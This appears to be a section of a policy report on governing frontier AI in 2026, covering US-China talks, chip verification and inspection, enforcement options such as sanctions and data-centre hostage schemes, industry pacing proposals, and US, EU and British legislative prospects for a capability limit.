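AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI.

President Trump told the same gathering that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. In the payoff example, this is roughly the position of the state that expects to win and isn't much afraid of losing control.

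ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei asked for an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common testing standards. The French foreign minister said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Britain's foreign minister said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create a "new global governance structure".

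China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". Fu wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, and promoted open-source models. Promoting open models conflicts with a capability limit, because no government can recall a model once its weights are public. Plan A would ban new open models at the frontier, although Kokotajlo says the plan would work without the ban.

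The day after the Security Council meeting, Xi Jinping visited the White House. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports, but they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an official who later mentions super intelligence may just mean AI.

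The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

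None of this limits AI capability. A country could have an officer approve every missile strike while training the most capable AI it could build, or keep to a strict capability limit while letting fairly simple drones choose their own targets. The United States and China have loosely agreed on who makes certain decisions, but not on how capable AI may become or how many AI workers each country may run.

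The new channel could still help. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Both governments could do that without promising to stop anything. The preparation would save time if either became frightened later.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

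Verification would probably start with chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and check that it reached a licensed buyer.

Older chips are harder to track, so under Plan A governments would trace them through the sales records of manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Owners would declare these sites or move their chips to approved ones, and each country would send auditors to the other's sites. The AI Futures Project estimates that this process could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

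If factories had shipped a million chips and inspectors found 985,000, the inspectors would know that 15,000 were missing, even if they had no idea where those chips were. They would also need to see broken chips, because otherwise a company could report working chips as scrap and send them to a secret site.

Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in a fibre cable travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the signal gets there and back within two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the key could answer from elsewhere, and today's chips probably need better protection against this.

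Governments could enforce a quota on how many chips each country may add just by finding the chips. A capability limit is harder to enforce because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a million permitted AI workers. Inspectors therefore have to learn something about the calculations without seeing every company's secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that verifying AI in large data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre, so money isn't the main obstacle.

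Plan A's supporters call the arrangement trustless, meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The two governments would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and each would have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. Friedman also notes that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many essential parts of the system don't exist yet. This is a fair objection to the word "trustless" but a weaker one to verification, because inspectors don't have to catch all cheating. In the payoff example, a 40% chance of catching it was enough even between governments with no fear of AI.

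False alarms may cause more trouble than missed cheating. If governments monitored 1,000 data centres and each produced an unexplained reading once every 50 years, they would get 20 false alarms a year. If a country really cheated once a decade, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It recommends that both sides test the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends by establishing whether the cause was error or malice.

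### What a covert project could do with the missing chips

If inspectors find 98.5% of chips, a cheating government might have the remaining 1.5%. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade with those chips to set off a runaway burst of AI progress and gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a member of the AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching expert level undetected before 2040.

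Some readers doubted this and asked why the covert project would need ten years when, in the scenario, the deal stops developers only about a year before they would have built superintelligence. The work would take longer because research needs compute for experiments, and Cotra's rough formula for the pace of research gives some idea of how much longer. If the covert project has one-thirtieth of a leading developer's compute but as much research labour, a year's work takes about five and a half years (the square root of 30). If AI workers running on the same scarce chips do most of the research, labour is also 30 times lower, and the work takes 30 years. An estimate of somewhat more than a decade is within this range, although the formula is too crude to confirm it.

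The estimate depends heavily on how many chips go missing. The scenario's covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. A project with the whole 1.5% would have three million. A government that saw a deal coming might well start diverting chips before anyone began counting. The AI Futures Project's estimate allows for a competent attempt at this, but sales records can't reveal much about a diversion that the seller helped to hide.

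Even 500,000 H100s, though weak compared with the legal projects, could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year if they did useful calculation 30% of the time. That is around ten times the probable size of the largest training runs of late 2026, so a covert project in the 2030s could train models far beyond today's. It would fall behind only if the legal projects kept advancing, which is one reason Plan A raises its ceiling.

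The other uncertainty is how much methods will improve, because a covert project could read the research that Plan A makes companies publish. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. Another reader thought this unlikely because about 90% of past progress in methods depended on scale. The first reader proposed restricting publication and having the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. A third participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of the method, and either could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if each government was too frightened of superintelligence to build it even when nobody was watching. In the payoff example, both would have to put the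 chance of losing control above 11%.

The AI Futures Project concludes that starting a covert project wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would have less than a 10% chance of victory in the group's scenario. One reader objected that China could win by signing the deal and cheating, since the deal would slow America down. But China would get that slowdown by signing, even if it didn't cheat. Still, a government might sign in bad faith, as the reader suggests, so its signature is weak evidence of its intentions.

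Whether a state gains by cheating depends mostly on the punishment. Suppose a covert project has a 10% chance of winning the 8 points, and a state that cheats but neither wins nor gets caught still gets 6. If getting caught restarts the race and leaves the state with 3, a covert project is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 7%. If getting caught leaves it with 5.5, the project is worthwhile up to a 40% chance.

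### Sanctions and sabotage

Sanctions are the punishment least likely to start a war. Other countries could refuse to sell a cheating state chips, the machines that make them or other goods it needs. But sanctions work slowly, and they would do little to slow a covert project that already had its chips and was within a few months of finishing. The United States and China can also retaliate. China is ahead of the United States in producing rare earths and most metals, so a US president who punished China could expect shortages at home. Sanctions make more sense for smaller offences, such as a late declaration or a refused visit, which a government might commit to test what it can get away with.

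States could sabotage a rival's AI projects without any agreement. In 2025, supporters of this approach set out a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Supporters think AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

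The threat of attack could make a government hesitate, and it might discourage racing where no treaty existed. But rivals would have to judge from outside when a project had become dangerous. A data centre that trains a superintelligence and one that runs ten million ordinary AI workers may look much the same from a satellite. Without inspections, a country could therefore attack the second kind, which a capability limit is supposed to allow. Both governments can pretend that a cyberattack never happened, but the victim can repair the damage and try again. Missiles do more lasting damage, but they would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders would have minutes to decide whether data centres were the only target. The risk of escalation is highest when the attacker is most afraid of being too late, because it then has the least time to check its evidence.

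### Data centres as hostages

Plan A proposes that the United States and China agree beforehand on how each could destroy the other's new data centres, to make doing so less dangerous. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China would build in a country such as Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded permission from the other. If one side cheated, the other could switch off or destroy the cheater's new data centres without attacking its homeland. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

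This is probably safer than bombing a rival's territory, but Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that it would work quickly enough, because by the 2030s a runaway burst of progress might take days. A cheating government could also copy its model weights elsewhere before it lost its data centres, send troops to defend the centres, or secretly disable the switches. Davidson suggests barring every country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If European AI caught up and some European data centres were within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

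Davidson worries most that the injured party wouldn't want to retaliate. Fear of retaliation deters attacks in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A it would protect the cheat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it could expect to lose its own. It would also fall further behind, from a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040 to only a tenth as much after mutual destruction, when each country would be left with the stored chips its rival couldn't destroy. Stopping the cheat from rebuilding would mean destroying chip factories and robots as well.

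The opposite danger is that somebody uses the switch for the wrong reason. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that radar can show a missile is coming, but the evidence for a runaway AI project would be closer to the opinions of a panel of experts who often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might start the destruction to gain an advantage, or an unstable leader might do it during a crisis over something else. Friedman adds that putting valuable data centres within a rival's reach could tempt either side to strike first.

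Davidson's possible remedy for hesitation is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres whenever they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but it would make false alarms much more dangerous. It would also go against the one thing Trump and Xi apparently agreed on in Shenzhen.

Each kind of enforcement has a different weakness. Sanctions are too weak to stop a project that is nearly finished, sabotage depends on guesses about what a data centre is doing, and the hostage arrangement requires leaders to wreck their own economy over evidence that may be ambiguous. Governments could combine them, using sanctions for small violations and reserving destruction for a proven attempt at superintelligence, but a cheat would then have a reason to keep each violation small.

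### How long such agreements last

Scott Alexander cites two nuclear agreements as precedents. The first is the series of START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The original treaty took effect in 1994 and its successor, New START, in 2011. With a short gap between them, they lasted about three decades. New START allowed each side to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the conflict over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

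The second is the 2015 agreement under which Iran restricted its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left in 2018 after a change of president, little more than two years after the limits took effect.

A war that had nothing to do with warhead counts damaged one agreement, and an election damaged the other. Secret cheating didn't end either. Friedman points out that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and its relative power change. An AI agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections in its first decade, along with any crisis over Taiwan.

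Two treaties aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. The AI Futures Project guesses that its deal has about an even chance of collapsing or badly weakening by 2040, which implies a risk of nearly 7% a year over ten years. At that rate, a shutdown meant to last 30 years would have about a one-in-eight chance of surviving intact.

AI is also harder to freeze than missiles. When New START expired, neither the United States nor Russia could suddenly build warheads a hundred times as fast as in 2011, when the treaty took effect. Iran is a closer parallel because it kept its scientists and much of its equipment under the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67%, but within three years of the American withdrawal, Iran was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

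### Restarting the race with more compute

If an AI agreement failed, the race could resume much faster than before, because countries would have added so many chips in the meantime. Davidson's estimate of 25 times as fast in 2033, or 600 times in 2040, is probably too high. A reader pointed out that some steps can't be hurried. For example, an experiment that needs a week to give a result would still need a week with a thousand times as many chips. But even a race five times as fast would give governments only weeks for decisions that would otherwise have taken months.

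Under Plan A, published methods that governments had forbidden as too dangerous would accumulate along with compute, and a country that left could start using all of them almost at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to compete, so if the agreement collapsed, the race might involve ten rivals instead of the original two main ones.

This makes the deal harder to keep over time. In the payoff example, suppose extra compute raises the prize for winning from 8 to 10. If nobody fears losing control, inspectors then need a 67% chance of catching a cheat in time, up from 40%. A faster race also gives them less time to do it.

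Plan A would give China access to published American research and let it close much of the gap in chips. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would be in a far stronger position than it is today, and might win because of its larger industrial base. An American president who expected the deal to fail would have good reason not to sign it. Davidson considers Chinese dominance a dire outcome, but thinks Plan A reduces the chance of AI taking over by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

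## Who at home would support or block a limit

A president who wanted a deal with China would need support at home. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, and only Congress can make it a federal crime to build forbidden AI. A capability limit would divide people differently from a quota on the number of AI workers, because the two would hurt different groups.

### Who gains and who loses

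| Group | Under a capability limit | Under a number quota |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | Lose the premium for having the best model | Sell fewer AI workers, at higher prices |
| AI companies that trail | Catch up with the leaders | Compete with richer rivals for permits |
| Investors | Keep growing sales but at thinner margins | Lose much of the growth in sales |
| Chip makers | Keep most of their customers | Lose sales directly |
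| Customers | Get cheaper AI that stops improving | Pay more for AI that may keep improving |
| Workers whose jobs AI can do | Keep only the jobs that need AI above the limit | Keep more jobs if the quota is very tight |
| Communities near data centres | See little change | See fewer new data centres |
| Security agencies | Give up superhuman tools, as do rivals who comply | Have fewer AI analysts and drones |

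Chip makers have the clearest reason to prefer a limit on what models can do over a quota on chips. Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer trains a new model on it or runs copies of an old one, so it could do well under a limit on models, while a quota would directly limit its sales.

AI companies would disagree about a cap on capability, because it would let followers catch up with the leaders. Once every company sells equally capable AI workers, none can charge more for better performance and they have to compete on price, which would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI but help their customers.

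Investors have a lot at stake in both kinds of rule, because a ceiling would threaten the profit on each AI worker and a quota would limit the number of workers. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic put its potential market at $30 trillion before it sold shares to the public. That is about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, and no company could earn even a modest share of it without running an enormous number of AI workers.

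A quota protects jobs only if it is very tight. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and does the work of an employee who earns $30 an hour. The employer will prefer the AI unless a permit adds at least $29 an hour. Since an AI worker can run all 8,760 hours of the year, the permit would have to cost about $254,000 a year. In the *AI 2040* scenario, companies pay less than that for a robot permit that could last several years, and most people still lose their jobs.

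Security agencies' position is harder to predict. They would want the best available tools for hacking and defence, but would also want to keep those tools from rivals. An agency might therefore support a strict limit for everyone except itself.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

The companies have their own alternative to a limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposes three steps:

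1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

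Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step needs government help because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei thinks the same proposal would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for a pause. The models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time would be worth more. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down now, but it could also justify stopping for a while, since researchers could still study the current models.

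Amodei's plan would pace AI development without capping capability, so a company that followed it perfectly could still build superintelligence, though it would take longer.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that the leaders of three of Anthropic's competitors agreed with the plan within hours: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) also describes the backing from Altman and Musk. But agreeing with an essay does not commit them to act, and the plan's most important step applies only if everyone else takes it too.

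### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, less than three weeks after the essay, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more critically, as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

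Anthropic went on to let METR's evaluators in during the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its security still wasn't good enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

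The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait partly to investor pressure.

How long the wait delays the next model depends on how much better each new model is at research. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers work at twice their unaided speed with the old model and 2.4 times with the new one. They can still use the old model during the wait, so they lose only a sixth of the work they would have done with the new one. The next model then arrives about 2.3 days late. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days.

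The wait matters more if AI research starts to accelerate itself, because each model might then be able to build its successor in a few days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for argument's sake that AI needs six more generations after that process begins. Six of the 14-day waits that Anthropic adopted would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits could supply roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, and says that Anthropic may extend it. Häggström compares pacing to driving slightly more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

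In the second essay, Amodei writes that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI would bring great benefits, and developers can, in Amodei's view, build it safely. The essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of them caps capability or the number of AI workers.

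Some of the companies' employees want stricter limits. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether future models could be released safely. Some of them believed the companies should stop training new models. An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly supported the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the engineer in a personal capacity.

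### Sacks's charge and the replies

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, answered the first essay by asking why companies need the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) gives the conservative version of this argument, that Anthropic can simply not build its next model if it thinks the model is dangerous. *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* (华尔街见闻), a Chinese summary of an interview with Sacks, reports that he sees the two leading AI companies as a duopoly and says they shouldn't use safety to bargain for exemptions from antitrust or liability law.

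The fear behind this is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A licence that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The larger company might willingly pay the fee to drive the smaller one out of the market.

But a company that slows down can't make its competitors do the same. If Anthropic stopped alone and OpenAI carried on, Anthropic would lose customers and the public would be hardly any safer. Companies can't easily agree to stop together either, because such an agreement might break antitrust law. Sacks is still right that a company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay.

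Other critics share Sacks's suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and so doesn't want the industry to police itself. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also disputes the comparison between METR's evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors have influence through the government's power to impose serious penalties, which METR lacks. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) likewise wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

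A leaked draft bill from Anthropic gave the critics some evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In the November essay, Amodei took a position closer to the critics', writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

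The charge of regulatory capture fits a speed limit better than a fixed ceiling. If the leading company is eight months ahead and every company has to move at half speed, its rivals need 16 months to reach the point where it is now, so a speed limit protects its lead. Under a ceiling, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. A company that wanted to use regulation to stay ahead would therefore ask for a speed limit and oppose a ceiling. Anthropic takes this position, but that doesn't show that this is its motive, because someone who sincerely believed in both the dangers and the benefits of AI could ask for the same thing.

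### The White House

Trump firmly opposed restrictions at the start of autumn, telling the United Nations on 22 September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reports. A week later he announced the accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord's audits and other layers of oversight binding.

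This was a change in tone more than in direction. At the same event Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. The government would therefore ask companies to check their models more carefully while helping them run many more copies, and it would limit neither the models' capability nor the number of copies.

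In November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He might sign a bill that made the accord's audits compulsory, but he seems much less likely to sign a ban.

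### The Act after the midterms

When Sanders and Casar introduced their Act in September, Republicans controlled Congress, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass. Its support came mainly from progressives. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they also hoped to make it a test for Democratic presidential candidates. Some people in the technology industry opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk and wants an enforceable deal with China, asked for "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors.

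Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be the party's first order of business, and that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is helping to push the Act. Wilkins is unsure whether moderate Democrats will join them.

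Democratic senators differed widely in their responses to Axios's report on the worried employees. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, which is close to Amodei's first step. Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up. Of the four senators Mills quotes, only Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a halt to advanced development. A large majority could therefore support doing something about AI without a majority supporting a capability limit.

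The election also can't be read as a vote for a limit. Transformer, an AI policy news site, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, although it thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

### What a bill would still need

Unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act. Committees would then have to approve it and the House pass it. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end the debate.

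Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a ban he opposed would need many Republican votes. Some Republican support seems possible, since Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attended the same conference on AI as Sanders in September. But two politicians who fear AI may disagree about whether to create a new federal department.

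A quota on the number of AI workers might pass the Senate more easily than a limit on their capability. The Senate can pass certain tax and spending bills with a simple majority, and a chip tax or permit auction might qualify if its main purpose were to raise money, while a criminal ban on capable AI would not. The president would still have to sign the bill, and chip makers would fight a tax much harder than they would fight a ceiling on capability.

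If a bill became law, even over Trump's veto, it would depend on him to nominate the head of the new department and on Congress to fund the department every year. Companies would probably challenge the law's loosest definitions in court.

States can act sooner. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. California could inspect companies based there, but if a state banned large training runs, companies might just move them to Texas. That is one reason it matters so much whether a federal law sets a minimum or a maximum for what states may require.

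### What voters object to

Several different opinions can sound like support for a limit. People may think AI is developing too fast, want the government to slow it down, want a ban on superintelligence, or want a ban even if it means giving up cheaper products or new medicines. A poll on only the first opinion provides very little evidence about the last. Someone who uses an AI worker every day could easily want slower progress and still be furious if the Act's precursor clauses took that worker away.

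Much of what Americans dislike about AI is unrelated to superintelligence. Cappelletti reports a poll, released shortly before 23 September 2026 by the Associated Press-NORC Center and an energy institute at the University of Chicago, in which 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Cappelletti doesn't give the sample size, but if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance would explain a difference of only four or five points, so the rise is probably real. Democrats accounted for much of it. The poll also found wider worry about the local effects of data centres.

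Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, thinks voters hate AI because they fear losing control. If so, a capability limit would address their main complaint. But WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which suggests the candidates thought voters cared more about those issues.

| Complaint | Capability limit at expert level | Number quota | More direct remedy |
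|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Little help | Helps if very tight | Retraining, income support or a dividend |
| Electricity bills and water use | Little help | Some help | Rules for data centres |
| Children's use of chatbots | No help | No help | Age limits and product rules |
| Loss of control over AI | Most help | Some help | The limit itself |

A capability limit could even make job losses worse. Suppose a company uses half of its compute for research and training, and the other half to run AI workers for customers. If a law stops it from training better models and it uses the first half to serve customers instead, it could have twice as many AI workers competing for people's jobs, while its data centres use about as much electricity as before.

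A limit might help in one way, by slowing the construction of data centres. Investors pay for many of them because they expect AI to become far more capable, and some would lose interest if a law ruled that out. But demand for today's AI already exceeds the supply of compute, so the ceiling would probably have to be low to make much difference.

Politicians can also address the complaints separately. Greg Landsman, a Democratic representative from Ohio, plans one large bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast reports. Sanders himself introduced a bill in June that would impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money in a public fund. A lawmaker could support both bills, tell voters that Congress had acted on AI, and never vote for a capability limit.

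Supporters of a limit could combine a ceiling on capability with other measures in one bill. Unions might back a ceiling that came with income support, and people near data centres might back one that came with a quota on chips. But every addition brings a new opponent. Nvidia, which has little reason to fight a ceiling by itself, would have strong reason to fight one attached to a chip quota.

### A government with too much power

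Whoever enforces a limit could misuse that power. Wilkins reports that the Act would require AI companies to give the secretary of the new department complete access to their computers and buildings. The secretary could also decide what counts as advanced AI and change the threshold as the technology improved. Besides the prison terms, the law would allow individual employees to be barred from the industry for ten years.

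A president could exploit these powers without openly breaking the law. The secretary might delay one company's charter because its chatbot criticised the government, or hint that approval would go faster if the company dropped a lawsuit. In a worse case, officials with access to every company's models might copy the best ones for the government's use. A rule meant to stop anyone from having superintelligence could then leave the state as the only owner of the country's most capable AI.

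The Act includes a board of experts, but its role is to advise and the secretary could ignore it. Several stronger safeguards are possible:

- The limit could bind the armed forces and intelligence agencies as well as companies. The sponsors' early summary forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" in a law doesn't include the federal government, so the safest course is for the law to name the agencies.
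- Different bodies could do different jobs. Independent evaluators could test the models, the department could apply the limit, and a judge could decide whether to close a company.
- Inspectors could examine models on the companies' own computers without being able to take the weights away.
- The department could have to publish its reasons for each decision and let companies appeal to a court.
- The law could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

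Outside evaluators such as METR avoid part of the problem because they can't send anyone to prison, but Karpf objects to relying on them for the same reason. A regulator strong enough to stop Anthropic or OpenAI could also bully them, so the best a law can do is split the regulator's powers among several officials.

Secret exemptions would be the most dangerous flaw in a limit. A limit that applied to everyone would keep the state from monopolising superintelligence, because nobody would have it. But if security agencies kept developing it in secret, the law would remove their competitors and most of the people able to notice. *AI 2040* proposes to prevent this by requiring companies to publish their research and by keeping many of them at a similar level.

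A ceiling also doesn't stop a government from running huge numbers of permitted AI workers as censors, investigators or police. A quota could, but only if it covered the government's own chips, and the officials using those workers would probably also issue the permits. With no limit, a company that reached superintelligence first could gain as much power as any ministry without ever facing an election.

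### Europe and Britain

Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, without officials having to approve models. The European Union is about to try something similar, with strict liability rules that start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under these rules, people can claim for injuries, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, which now includes software, but not for losing their job to an AI worker. The rules also set no ceiling on capability.

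Unlike Sacks, the EU combines liability with regulation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold, but crossing it would mean a pause instead of these extra duties.

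The balance of interests is also different in Europe. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a capability limit would cost European companies and their investors relatively little. European customers would lose more if the best models became unavailable to them. The EU could keep a forbidden model out of its market of about 450 million people, but it couldn't stop anyone from training the model outside the EU. No single leader can veto an EU law as Trump can veto an American one, but an EU law usually needs the approval of the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

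Britain could pass a limit faster than either. A prime minister with a solid majority in the House of Commons can get most bills through Parliament, and no monarch has refused to approve one since 1708. But ministers also control most of Parliament's time, so a bill the government doesn't support is hard to pass. The British bill to ban superintelligence therefore depends heavily on whether ministers adopt it.

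Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives British ministers something to lose that most European governments don't have. A strict national limit might lead Google to move the work and some of the researchers to California, where they would carry on. Britain's foreign minister has instead promised to seek global safety standards through the G20. Britain would then not have to act alone, but the United States would have to agree.
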